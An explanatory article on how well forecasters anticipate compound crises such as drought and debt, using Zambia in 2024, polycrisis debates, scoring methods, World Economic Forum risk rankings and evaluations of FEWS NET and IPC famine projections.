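# How Well Forecasters Anticipate Interacting Slow-Moving Crises

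## Interacting slow-moving crises and the kinds of forecast made about them

Interacting slow-moving crises are emergencies that build over months or years and make one another worse, such as a drought and a debt crisis in the same country, or a war that raises the prices of both fuel and bread. Climatologists forecast rainfall, food security analysts forecast hunger, and economists forecast growth, inflation and default. Fewer people forecast these outcomes jointly, though finance ministries and aid agencies have to plan for the combination.

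Zambia went through a short version in 2024. The rains failed under El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to dry out southern Africa. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, reports in *Zambia Third Review Under the Arrangement Under the Extended Credit Facility* (2024) that the drought destroyed 40 percent of the planted maize and affected more than 9 million people, 43 percent of the population. Zambia draws most of its electricity from dams, so the drought also cut its power supply. The IMF economist Spahia (2025), in *Zambia*, reports that electricity output at Lake Kariba fell by 80 percent at its lowest point and that cities such as Lusaka had power cuts of up to 20 hours a day. The government had to import maize and electricity while it had less of both to export. It began revising its budget while restructuring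 its debt, and the IMF enlarged its loan by about $386 million. Inflation reached 15.7 percent in October, nearly twice the top of the official target band. The IMF (2024) attributed this to food prices and an earlier fall in the currency.

A *stressor* is a condition that pushes a system toward crisis. Zambia had at least two, drought and debt. An *amplifier* makes the harm from another stressor more likely or more severe, as the country's dependence on dams did. Debt was both a stressor and an amplifier, because it also left the government less able to pay for relief. A *compound event* is two or more stressors or crises that coincide or follow closely and together do harm. A *cascade* is a compound event in which one crisis helps to cause the next, as the failed harvest helped to cause the jump in food prices. The drought only coincided with the debt trouble, which came first and had other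 origins.

Disaster researchers use narrower terms. In *Understanding Polycrisis*, Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) reserve "cascading disaster" for a rapid sequence like Japan's in March 2011, when an earthquake set off a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant. They use "compound disaster" for events with separate origins that coincide, such as the desert locusts and COVID-19 that struck eastern Africa in 2020.

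### Slow stresses and sudden breaks

"Slow-moving" describes the build-up. The break itself may take a day. Mark and colleagues illustrate this with a bridge. Corrosion of the supports is a *stress*, which grows gradually over a long time. A burst of extreme wind is a *trigger*, which is brief and large. They write risk as a product:

risk = causal factor × vulnerability × exposure

The causal factor is the wind or the corrosion, vulnerability is how much damage it would do to the bridge, and exposure is how much of it the bridge gets because of its location. A bridge that any tornado would wreck is in little danger where tornadoes are rare. Because the three terms multiply, a slow rise in vulnerability makes the same gust do more damage each year, and a crisis can seem to come without warning even though the trigger was ordinary.

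Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and their co-authors used this distinction to build the best-known general account. They picture a system as a ball resting in a basin. Stresses such as mounting debt or a warming climate make the basin shallower over years or decades. A trigger then knocks the ball out, and the crisis is the harmful, unstable period before the ball settles again, in the old basin or a new one. In the financial crisis of 2008, the stresses were the growing trade in opaque securities tied to overvalued housing and the interdependence of banks' balance sheets. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

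Stresses tend to change somewhat predictably, but triggers mostly do not. A forecaster can therefore often tell that a system has become fragile well before anyone can tell when it will break. Warnings based on fragility are useful but prone to be false alarms, since a fragile system may last for years.

Lawrence and his co-authors define a crisis as involving actual harm. Mark and colleagues say it begins earlier, when risk is high and rising and someone has to make urgent decisions. Their definition includes the Cuban missile crisis, even though the missiles were never launched. Two forecasters who agree on every fact could therefore give different probabilities of "a crisis" next year because they are using different definitions.

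### Three ways crises become linked

A *polycrisis* is a set of causally linked crises in several global systems that do more harm together than they would separately. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the term in the 1990s, and it spread widely after the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023. Zambia's drought alone would not qualify because it was confined to one country and its neighbours. Lawrence and his co-authors describe three main ways that crises become linked.

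Crises can be linked by a common cause. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the sanctions that followed disrupted energy and food supplies at the same time, though either shortage could have happened without the other. A forecaster who treated the two as independent would have far underestimated the chance of both happening.

One crisis can also trigger another. During COVID-19, governments spent heavily to protect households and firms, and the spending helped to set off inflation. Because these crises happen in sequence, a forecaster who sees the first has some time before the second, and the sequence may stop at any step.

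The third possibility is feedback between systems. Food insecurity makes poor households spend on food the money they might have spent on schooling or a small business, which keeps them poor and less able to buy food. Such a loop has no natural end, so the harm depends on how long it runs and what interrupts it. Feedback is the hardest of the three to forecast with a simple list of events and probabilities.

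Real cases mix these. In Zambia, the chain from harvest to food prices was a domino effect, but the region's drought was also a common cause. It left Zambia needing to import electricity, and Spahia notes that neighbouring countries had dried out too, which limited how much Zambia could buy from them.

### The dispute over polycrisis

The historian Niall Ferguson has dismissed the polycrisis as "just history happening". Mark and colleagues report a more specific objection, that people readily see connections between weakly related phenomena. In *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis*, Daniel Drezner accepts that a more interconnected world may be open to interconnected catastrophe, but he objects that those who warn of one assume powerful feedback effects "that may not actually exist". He also cites the economist Noah Smith's view that the world economy is full of "mechanisms that push back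 against shocks". As an example, Drezner noted in early 2023 that the shortages of container ships and computer chips that had dominated 2021 had already turned into gluts.

The defenders answer that the way the world's systems are connected has changed. Homer-Dixon, in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, argues that systems are especially prone to cascading failure when they are both highly connected and highly uniform. In a field of genetically identical corn, for example, a blight can spread because the stalks are close together, and it is equally deadly to each because they are the same. He sees both properties growing in trade, finance, software and food. Container port traffic, for instance, has more than tripled since 2000. Meanwhile, the Earth absorbs at least 0.9 watts per square metre more energy than it sheds, which stresses many systems at the same time. Asher Miller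 of the Post Carbon Institute responds directly to the point about shortages in Resilience's *Is “Polycrisis” the Right Word for Our Times?* (2023). Following the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, he argues that complex societies meet each problem with more complexity, which works for a while but leaves them less able to cope later. The historian Tooze, who did much to popularise the term in 2022, argues in *Polycrisis revisited* that the situation has since become more extreme in many ways and in some places.

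Homer-Dixon's argument is a good reason to expect more cascades in general, but it does not measure the particular links between crises that a forecaster needs. Miller's reply is harder to use, because any recovery could count as a postponed collapse. The research literature has not supplied the missing measurements. Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis*, screened 2,299 publications and analysed 59. Most of the 59 described the interactions between crises in narrative form, a handful drew conceptual maps, and only one used system dynamics modelling, which simulates how quantities build up and act on one another. Most of those that named causes did not trace the path from cause to crisis. The critics are therefore largely right about the state of the evidence, although unmeasured links may still be strong.

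Zambia's experience partly supports both sides. The drought affected food prices, power supply and the budget, but the budget did not deteriorate as a simple causal chain would predict. In November 2024 the IMF projected a primary surplus (a surplus before interest payments) of 0.9 percent of GDP for the year, whereas the lending programme had allowed for a deficit of 0.7 percent. This was partly because the government could borrow little at home and had to hold down spending. Still, the IMF later judged that the economy had "proved more resilient than initially envisaged". In 2025 Zambia harvested a record maize crop and, by the IMF's estimate, its economy grew by 5.2 percent. A forecaster who traced the drought's effects through to debt but ignored the buffers would probably have predicted a worse outcome.

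Charbonneau and Giguère (2025), in *The Polycrisis and the Uncertainty Possibility Space*, support the polycrisis research programme but think it is difficult in practice to track all the causal mechanisms. They regard the combined uncertainties of climate, ecology and human action as a serious problem for probabilistic methods. They recommend methods for "decision-making under deep uncertainty", which are used to find plans that would work across many futures when people cannot agree on the odds. This advice seems about right for the state of several global systems in 2050, but it goes too far if it means giving up on probabilities for next season's harvest or next year's inflation, where long records exist.

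### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and warnings

Institutions that issue statements about the future make this choice in different ways, but people call all of these statements "forecasts". The examples in the table are invented, except for the warming range, which comes from Spahia.

| Kind of statement | What its issuer commits to | Example | Typical issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability forecast | A chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a defined event happens by a date | "There is a 30 percent chance that inflation exceeds 15 percent in December" | Climate centres on El Niño, surveys of economists, forecasting tournaments |
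| Projection | A value or range that follows if stated assumptions hold | Zambia warms by 1.5 to 3°C by 2050, depending on global emissions | The IMF and World Bank, climate modelling groups |
| Scenario | A consistent account of one possible future, usually with no probability | "The rains fail for a second year while the copper price falls" | Central banks in stress tests, climate researchers, government planners |
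| Warning | A judgement that the danger justifies action now | "Southern districts face severe hunger by January unless aid arrives" | Famine early warning agencies, UN food agencies, weather services |

In practice, people often mix up these kinds of forecast. In its June 2024 table, the IMF labels its 2.3 percent growth figure for Zambia a projection. By November the IMF had lowered it to 1.2 percent, and the newspaper Business Recorder reported both numbers as forecasts. Readers often treat projections as forecasts too, and overlook the assumptions behind them. An IMF projection for a borrowing country typically assumes that the government will carry out the agreed programme, so an error may reflect a change of policy as much as a mistake about the economy.

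The four also call for different tests. One can grade a probability forecast against what happened, using scoring rules that reward both accuracy and honest confidence. It is fair to grade a projection the same way only to the extent that its assumptions came true. The fair tests of a scenario are whether its parts are consistent with one another, which techniques such as cross-impact balances examine, and whether it exposed a weakness in somebody's plans, not whether it came true.

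Warnings are hard to evaluate as forecasts because the decision to issue one depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on the likelihood of a crisis. Suppose an agency warns whenever it thinks famine is at least 20 percent likely. If its probabilities are sound, most of the warnings it issues at 20 percent will not be followed by famine. It may still be right to issue every one, since sending food that isn't needed does far less harm than sending it too late. Successful relief can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm by preventing the famine.

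### Base rates, lead times and conditions

The natural starting point for a forecast is the *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Spahia counts more than 10 extreme weather events in Zambia in the decades after 2000 and fewer than 5 in the two decades before. That is 0.4 or more a year after 2000 and less than 0.25 before, so the starting estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. This is a standing problem for slow-moving crises because the stresses themselves shift the base rate, and most of the cases come from older records of conditions that have partly changed. Better reporting of disasters can also make a rate appear to rise.

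*Lead time* is the interval between a forecast and the period it is about. Accuracy usually falls as lead time increases. In June 2024 the IMF projected that Zambian inflation would be 15.0 percent at the end of that year, six months ahead. The IMF (2025) later gave the figure as 16.7 percent, so the projection was 1.7 points too low. The June 2024 projection for the end of 2025, eighteen months ahead, was 7.9 percent. By August 2025, with four months of the year left, the IMF had raised it by 3.2 points to 11.1 percent. Two examples from one country cannot establish a general pattern, but a claim of accuracy is hard to assess without knowing the lead time.

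A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens. In a made-up example, the chance of a severe drought next year is 20 percent. The chance of a food price spike is 60 percent if the drought comes and 10 percent if it does not. The overall chance of a spike is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20 percent, and the chance of both drought and spike, their *joint probability*, is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent. A forecaster who treated the events as unrelated and multiplied their separate chances of 20 percent would get 4 percent, a third of the correct figure.

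Conditional forecasts, like projections, contain an "if", but the condition is also assigned a probability, so the two can be combined. They don't show what causes the outcome. The 60 percent could reflect drought driving up prices, or a third factor, such as a war, that tends to raise prices in the same years as drought. Someone who only wants to know what to expect can use the figure in either case, but a government deciding whether irrigation would prevent the price spike needs to know whether drought is the cause.

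## How to define a compound crisis and score a forecast of it

The statement "a food and debt crisis is coming" is neither right nor wrong until someone says how much hunger and what kind of debt trouble would count. Before giving a probability, a forecaster has to fix a threshold, a place, a deadline, a data source and a rule for when two crises count as one joint event. For an invented country with regular hunger assessments and foreign bondholders, the question might read:

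> Between 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2029, will at least 20 percent of the national population be in IPC Phase 3 or worse, and will the government miss a foreign-currency bond payment and fail to make it within the grace period?

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-step scale of acute food insecurity that runs from 1 (minimal) to 5 (famine). In Phase 3, households go short of food, or avoid doing so only by selling things they need to earn a living. The question needs to specify whether 20 percent refers to the national population or to the people analysed. These numbers can be very different because IPC analyses sometimes leave out cities or whole districts. Agencies also revise their figures, so the question needs to specify whether the first or last published figure counts. If no analysis appears by the end of 2029, the question should be void. A war could stop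 the surveys, and settling the question as "no" would then reward forecasters who missed the worst outcome.

The threshold should be one the country crosses only sometimes. If a fifth of the population reaches Phase 3 in most lean seasons (the months before the harvest), the food half of the question is nearly always true and forecasters are mainly estimating the chance of default. The debt half can also be true from the start. Zambia was already restructuring its debt when the rains failed in 2024, so "Zambia is in debt distress" was true before the drought began. Asking whether the country will move from below the threshold to above it avoids this problem.

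The loosest rule for a "joint" crisis requires only that both crises occur in the same window. A stricter rule requires them to overlap by a few months. The strictest requires that one helped cause the other, so a judge has to decide what would have happened without the first. It is probably best to score forecasts by the loosest rule and give the causal question to a separate panel, whose members can disagree without delaying the score. The window has to be long enough for a cascade to finish. Hunger from a failed harvest can peak a year after the planting rains, and a default may take longer, so the example allows two years.

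A forecaster should also give a probability for each crisis separately. If the food crisis is 30 percent likely and the default 20 percent, the probability of both would be 6 percent if they were independent, and it cannot exceed 20 percent, the probability of the less likely crisis. A joint forecast of 15 percent therefore shows how strong a link the forecaster assumes between the two.

### Measures of accuracy and skill

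Suppose first that a forecaster either warns or does not. Let *a* be the number of hits (a warning, then a crisis), *b* the false alarms (a warning but no crisis), *c* the misses (a crisis without a warning) and *d* the quiet cases without a warning. Then:

accuracy = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

hit rate = a / (a + c)

false alarm ratio = b / (a + b)

Some forecasters instead report b / (b + d), the share of cases with no crisis in which they warned of one. This figure is usually far smaller for rare events, so readers have to check which of the two is reported.

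Probability forecasts need other measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and forecasters get their lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p = q.

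Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. To measure it, a scorer sorts the forecasts into groups, with *n* forecasts at probability *p* in each, and compares *p* with the share *f* of events that happened:

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n(p − f)²

Skill compares the forecaster with a simple standard, such as the base rate or persistence:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / standard's Brier score)

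A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1. Zero means no better than the standard, and a negative number means worse.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of measure matters. Forty countries over five years make 200 country-years, and 10 of them contain a joint food and debt crisis, a base rate of 5 percent. One forecaster always says "no", and a second always gives a probability of 5 percent. A third gives 40 percent to 20 country-years, 8 of which contain a crisis, and 1 percent to the other 180, 2 of which contain one. Any probability of 20 percent or more counts as a warning.

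| Forecaster | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" (0 percent) | 95% | 0% | No warnings | 0.0500 | −0.05 |
| Always 5 percent | 95% | 0% | No warnings | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 40 percent or 1 percent | 93% | 80% | 60% | 0.0339 | 0.29 |

The forecaster who always says "no" is right 95 percent of the time but misses every crisis and has slightly negative skill. Ranking forecasters by accuracy puts the only useful one last. The hit rate is a better measure, but it depends on the cut-off for issuing a warning. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the third forecaster would never issue a warning and would look identical to the first. Calibration is not enough either, because the forecaster who always says 5 percent is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between countries.

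In a real test, the base rate should come from earlier years, since nobody yet knows the rate for the next five years. Where crises persist for years, as hunger often does, the persistence forecast is harder to beat than the base rate.

Good overall calibration can also hide bias in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, over periods from hours to years. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts of joint crises two years ahead are probably a tiny share of a platform's total, so its overall calibration is weak evidence of how well calibrated those forecasts are.

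### Too few independent cases

Only ten of the two hundred country-years contain a crisis, and if a single El Niño caused six of those, the record holds closer to five separate events. The margin of error is wide even when cases are independent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance in each of twenty cases will see between 4 and 12 crises about 96 percent of the time, so observed rates anywhere from 20 to 60 percent are compatible with good calibration.

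Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, faced this problem with a model of linked global risks. The historical record contained too few events to show how precise the model's predictions were. They therefore used the model, with known settings, to generate long artificial records and measured how precision depended on the amount of data. The results indicate roughly how much historical data such a model would need, but only if the world behaves like the model.

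One remedy is to score the components as well, since rainfall, harvests, food prices and bond yields supply many more outcomes than joint crises do. But component scores do not test the link between the components. A scorer can also count each drought or war as one case, even if it hits several countries, and report an uncertainty range with the score.

A longer forecast window captures more events but delays scoring. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analyses judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the cumulative risk of rare, slow-moving political changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting changes to national borders. A good record on one slow-moving danger may therefore be weak evidence of skill at forecasting another.

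### Forecasters who grade themselves

The organization that made a forecast often judges whether it came true. In food security, the same analysts may publish a projection and, some months later, the classification used to score it. An analyst who expected an emergency may read ambiguous surveys as evidence of one.

Publishers of risk lists can claim success even more easily. GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* grades the ten risks that its parent company, the consultancy Eurasia Group, had named for the year. The first was that a lack of international leadership would get a lot worse, and the reviewers judged it "an easy call". It is hard to imagine a year in which that forecast would have failed. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* reviews twenty years of its own rankings and describes its respondents' worries about conflict as "validated" by Russia's invasion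 of Ukraine and other wars. It charts how the rankings changed but does not systematically count hits and misses.

It is best to score a forecast against data the forecaster does not produce. This is fairly easy for debt, because creditors notice when a government fails to pay. For hunger, market prices and independent nutrition surveys can serve as a check. Where the outcome calls for judgement, two people who have not seen the forecast should assess the outcome separately, using criteria published in advance.

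### Warnings that change the outcome

Famine warnings can help prevent famine, but a public forecast of default can help cause default, since it may frighten lenders and raise the government's borrowing costs. Recht (2026) calls this "the self-fulfilling property of prediction" in *Beyond the Forecast*, an essay on teaching a graduate seminar about forecasting. In a joint crisis the two effects can conflict, because a government that borrows to import food may prevent hunger but bring default closer.

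Forecasters can handle this by forecasting the outcome both with and without aid. Suppose a food crisis is 70 percent likely without extra aid and 20 percent likely with it, and the aid is 80 percent likely to arrive. The overall probability of a crisis is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 30 percent. If the aid arrives and no crisis follows, a scorer can grade the overall forecast, the forecast with aid and the forecast that aid would arrive. The 70 percent forecast can't be graded, because it applied only if the aid didn't arrive. Forecasters should still record it, because it explains why the agency raised the alarm, and anyone who later calls the warning mistaken has to dispute that estimate.

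A scorer can check the 70 percent indirectly. Rainfall and the size of the harvest are fixed before most aid arrives, so the scorer can see whether the forecaster got those right. Comparing districts that received aid with districts that did not is more likely to mislead, because donors tend to help the worst-hit places first. The districts left out are probably milder cases and will make the forecast without aid look too pessimistic. "Aid" also needs its own threshold, such as half rations for at least half the people in Phase 3 by a given month.

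### Erika Mouynes's grading of year-ahead outlooks

Many published outlooks can't be scored because they contain no question that anyone could settle. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks published over a decade by fifteen institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Citi, the advisory firm Teneo and the IMF. She used a public rubric, and a second researcher independently scored every outlook. According to Mouynes, the format includes no odds or deadlines, so forecasters can't be proved wrong. About 22 of the outlooks (16%) named the event that went on to move markets, and three said how it would affect a portfolio.

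The 16 percent is hard to interpret. Her commentary, in the magazine *Fortune*, gives the totals but not the rubric's criteria, so a reader cannot tell from it how she chose each year's event or how closely an outlook had to describe it. If there was one event a year, the 135 outlooks concern only about ten events, and a single widely expected one could account for most of the 22 hits. Her totals count only hits, which favours whoever publishes the longest list of risks, though she does mention one prominent false alarm, the recession that most big banks forecast for 2023. She also gives no simple baseline for comparison, such as naming last year's event again. This is a little surprising, because she points out that comparison with a benchmark exposed fund managers' poor results. Over the 15 years to 2025, nine in ten actively managed funds holding large American companies did worse than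 the S&P 500 share index. She says the banks' year-end targets for that index did worse than a coin flip, but she cites only two years, 2022 and 2023.

Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, is the founder and chief executive of Pixbae Advisory Strategies, a geopolitical advisory firm. She recommends outlooks that state what will happen to an investor's money, and by when, if a given event occurs. This is good advice, but a firm like hers could sell such outlooks, so it would help if someone without a stake repeated the grading. The count of three is the more robust finding. Even if a harsh rubric had made that count ten times too low, more than three-quarters of the outlooks would still have left out the path from event to consequence, the part a forecast of a compound crisis most needs.

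### The record of the World Economic Forum's rankings

The World Economic Forum has published a Global Risks Report every year since 2006, based largely on surveys of experts and leaders. *The Global Risks Report 2026* states in its preface that it "does not offer predictions". But for many years the Forum ranked risks by likelihood as well as impact, so it is reasonable to compare those rankings with what followed.

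*Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* (Costola, Donadelli and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the top five risks by impact and by likelihood for each year from 2007 to 2019. A collapse in asset prices ranked first for impact in 2007, the year before the financial crash, but only fifth for likelihood. It topped both lists in 2008, when the American mortgage crisis was already under way, and stayed there through 2010, after the worst had passed. Pandemics ranked fourth for impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008. Infectious disease returned to the impact list in second place in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but was absent from 2016 to 2019. It never made the likelihood list between 2007 and 2019. *Integrating science to address food and health within Global Agenda 2030* records that in January 2020, with COVID-19 already spreading in China, the five long-term risks ranked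 most likely were all climate-related.

GARP, an association of risk professionals, published the Forum's defence in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*. Emilio Granados Franco, lead author of the Forum's 2020 edition, pointed out that the 2016 edition had warned that Ebola would not be the last pandemic. That is true, and a low rank for likelihood need not have been a mistake. A pandemic with a 3 percent chance of starting each year belongs below extreme weather, which strikes somewhere every year. But nobody can compute a Brier score for a rank, because it has no probability attached. The lists also seem to follow the news, which makes them resemble a persistence forecast. The Forum itself links the rise of armed conflict in its 2014–2015 rankings to the escalation of the war in Syria.

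The latest edition is vague in the same way. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), respondents to the survey behind the January 2026 report named geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, capital restrictions and the use of supply chains as weapons) as a top concern for the next two years. The United States and Iran then went to war, and the Strait of Hormuz was closed. Nobody had written down a rule beforehand for deciding whether such events would count as a hit.

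A few researchers have tried to test the rankings systematically. The most direct test is a preprint, *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases*, which compares the likelihoods published from 2006 to 2024 with historical shocks and reports "consistent misalignment across most risk categories".

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports a more favourable result, but from an easier test. The researchers took the likelihoods that more than 1,000 experts had given to 50 risks for the 2013 report and compiled a monthly record of which risks were active from 2000 to 2012. In their model, a risk can start by itself or be set off by an active neighbour. The model with links between risks fitted the record significantly better than one without them. The experts' ratings set how likely each risk was relative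 to the others, while the rates at which risks start by themselves or set off others were estimated from the historical record. Since the events came before the ratings, the fit tests how well experts summarise the past. Some of the risks are also closer to permanent conditions than to events. In simulations with the fitted model, severe income disparity was active 90 percent of the time, so a forecaster who always said "yes" to it would be 90 percent accurate.

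For compound crises, the Forum's map of links between risks matters more than its rankings. *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports* (Niu, Korniss and Szymanski, 2019) compares one such map with a network built from Wikipedia's daily news summaries for 2000–2014, which links two risks if they appear in the same running story. Of the 170 links in the Forum's map, 121 (71 percent) also appeared in the news network. About 94 would have matched by chance, because the news network linked 224 of the 406 possible pairs among 29 risks. The experts clearly did better than chance, though by less than the 71 percent suggests. They also left out 103 links that the news network contained, including one between asset bubbles and large-scale migration. Some of those links may be spurious, because two risks can share a news story without either having caused the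 other.

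## How accurate food security warnings have been

Hunger forecasts are easier to grade than forecasts of geopolitical risk, because agencies project hunger on the IPC scale and later report what happened on the same scale. Two systems do this in dozens of countries. One is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) founded in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa. The other is the IPC itself, a partnership of 16 organisations that maintains the scale and brings together national groups of analysts to apply it.

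### From rainfall to a projected phase

FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* describes the eight steps its analysts follow every four months to project food security over the next eight months. They choose the area and period, classify current conditions, and state their assumptions about the future. They then estimate how the assumed conditions would affect poor households' income and sources of food. They use these estimates to classify the households and then the whole area. Finally, they list events that could change the result.

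In a hypothetical example, a farming district is in Phase 2 in October. The seasonal forecast gives a 45 percent chance of poor rains, 33 percent of average rains and 22 percent of good rains. The analysts therefore assume poor rains and a harvest a third below normal. They also expect maize prices to rise by half and fighting to close the road to the main market. A poor family's own grain would run out in January instead of April, and its earnings would buy only part of what it lacks. Planned food aid would fill the gap for most families, but a quarter of the population would still go short. The analysts project Phase 3, because an area is classified by the worst phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached.

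The one-fifth rule can make small errors look large and hide large ones. If analysts expect 21 percent of people to be in Phase 3 and the true figure is 19 percent, the projection is wrong by a whole phase. If the true figure is 60 percent, the projection still counts as correct.

Analysts also drop the probabilities early in the process. In *Food Security Tipping Points*, a dissertation on famine warning, Krishnamurthy Reddiar (2020) notes that East Africa's regional climate forecasts give probabilities of only 33 to 45 percent, and that FEWS NET analysts build on the most likely outcome. A scenario that combines several such assumptions can be more likely than any other and still be improbable. If the assumptions about rain, prices and conflict were independent and had chances of 45, 60 and 70 percent, all three would hold only 19 percent of the time. The projected phase could still occur,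 since other combinations can lead to it.

Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, objects that none of the established systems publishes testable probabilities. Pedersen sells subscriptions to a rival system, but the objection is sound. Without such probabilities, evaluators mostly count how often the projected phase was exactly right.

For IPC projections, by contrast, government, UN and charity analysts pool household surveys, malnutrition measurements, prices and climate forecasts, and have to agree on a phase. In Somalia they usually do this twice a year, after the main rainy seasons. Requiring agreement limits the influence of any one analyst's hunches, but Krishnamurthy Reddiar points out that a government fighting a war cannot lead an impartial analysis of how the war will affect food supplies.

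### What the evaluations found

In the broadest evaluation, *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, Backer and Billing (2021) compared FEWS NET's projections for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020 with its later reports of current conditions. They found that 84 percent of the projections were correct. Accuracy dropped sharply as food insecurity rose, and wrong projections were more often too severe than too mild. Most places are not in crisis at any given time, so the 84 percent mainly reflects areas that were in Phase 1 or 2.

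That figure means little without a simple baseline. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) compared FEWS NET's projections with two such baselines for 24 African countries and Yemen, using reports from 2016 onward. The near-term projections were right 78 percent of the time. A persistence forecast, which repeated the last reported phase, was right 76 percent of the time, and repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier was right 67 percent of the time.

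The analysts thus removed only about a twelfth of persistence's errors. Their forecasts could still be useful, because a persistence forecast can never foresee a change, and the phase changed in about 24 percent of cases. If the analysts correctly projected half of those changes, they gained 12 percentage points of accuracy over persistence, but must have lost about 10 by projecting changes that did not happen. That could be worthwhile for an aid agency, depending on how many of the missed changes and false alarms involved Phase 3 or worse. The overall accuracy figures do not show this.

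Accuracy also varied widely between countries. It was about 92 percent in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions change little, but 60 percent in South Sudan and 57 percent in Somalia. Bertetti and colleagues attribute most of South Sudan's errors to conflict. In Somalia, accuracy was especially poor in late 2019, when heavy rain and flash floods followed a long drought and the rainfall forecasts had been badly wrong. Average accuracy across countries was about 3 percent lower from 2020 onward than in 2017–2019, even though more data had become available.

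Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (2020, also a chapter of Krishnamurthy Reddiar's dissertation), looked more closely at the causes of error in six countries in the Greater Horn of Africa from 2011 to 2019. FEWS NET was right from 80 percent of the time in South Sudan to 95 percent in Uganda. More usefully, they counted 3,014 times when an area entered Phase 3 or worse, or fell deeper into crisis, and found that FEWS NET had projected 65 percent of them. It did better in areas where such changes were frequent, perhaps because its analysts had more experience of what caused them.

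They conclude that uncertainty in weather forecasts mattered twice as much as conflict for FEWS NET's accuracy. This seems to be based on two correlations with accuracy, 0.49 for the skill of the seasonal climate forecast and −0.33 for the logarithm of the number of conflict events. Squaring these gives 0.24 and 0.11, a ratio of roughly two to one. But the first correlation compares seasons and the second compares places, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Their review of FEWS NET's own reports found a much larger gap, linking 83 percent of errors to droughts and floods and 13 percent to conflict. Weather mattered more by both methods, at least in a region where so many people depend on rain-fed crops and grazing, but the order could be different in Yemen or Gaza.

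*How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found that warnings for Ethiopia were highly accurate overall, but that accuracy fell significantly during the El Niño of 2015–2016. El Niño usually brings extra rain to much of East Africa. Forecasters who relied on that pattern expected extra rain again, but this El Niño coincided with severe drought.

*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent evaluation and the only one to grade the IPC partners' projections alongside FEWS NET's. It covers Somalia from 2017 to 2025. FEWS NET projected the correct phase in 61.8 percent of cases, too severe a phase in 26.6 percent and too mild a phase in 11.6 percent. The IPC was correct in 64.5 percent of cases, too severe in 22.0 percent and too mild in 13.6 percent. More than nine in ten of the errors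 were off by a single phase.

A difference of one phase can matter a lot, however. Both systems' projections of Phase 3 or 4 were right less than half the time, and a projection of Phase 4 was followed by a milder phase more often than by Phase 4. Some of the largest errors came in 2018, after the 2017 drought had eased. Analysts tended to expect a drought's effects to last longer than they did.

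| Evaluation | Places and years | Projections graded | Unit | Accuracy | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–2020 | FEWS NET, medium-term | Grid squares | 84% | Too severe |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | FEWS NET, near-term | Districts split by livelihood | 78% (Somalia 57%) | Not reported overall |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Six countries in the Greater Horn, 2011–2019 | FEWS NET, next season | Districts, or livelihood zones in Somalia | 80–95% by country (Somalia 85%) | Too mild |
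| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | FEWS NET, about 4–8 months ahead | Districts | 61.8% | Too severe |
| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | IPC, about 1–6 months ahead | Districts | 64.5% | Too severe |

### Why the figures disagree

Three of these studies put FEWS NET's accuracy in Somalia at 85, 57 and 62 percent. They cover different years and lead times, and they also calculate accuracy differently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues divided Somalia into 19 large livelihood zones, which are areas where people get their food and income in similar ways, and weighted their results by population. Bertetti and colleagues used many smaller areas and gave each the same weight regardless of population. They also criticise the grid used by Backer and Billing, because a large area with one type of farming fills many squares, so a single correct projection for it is counted many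 times.

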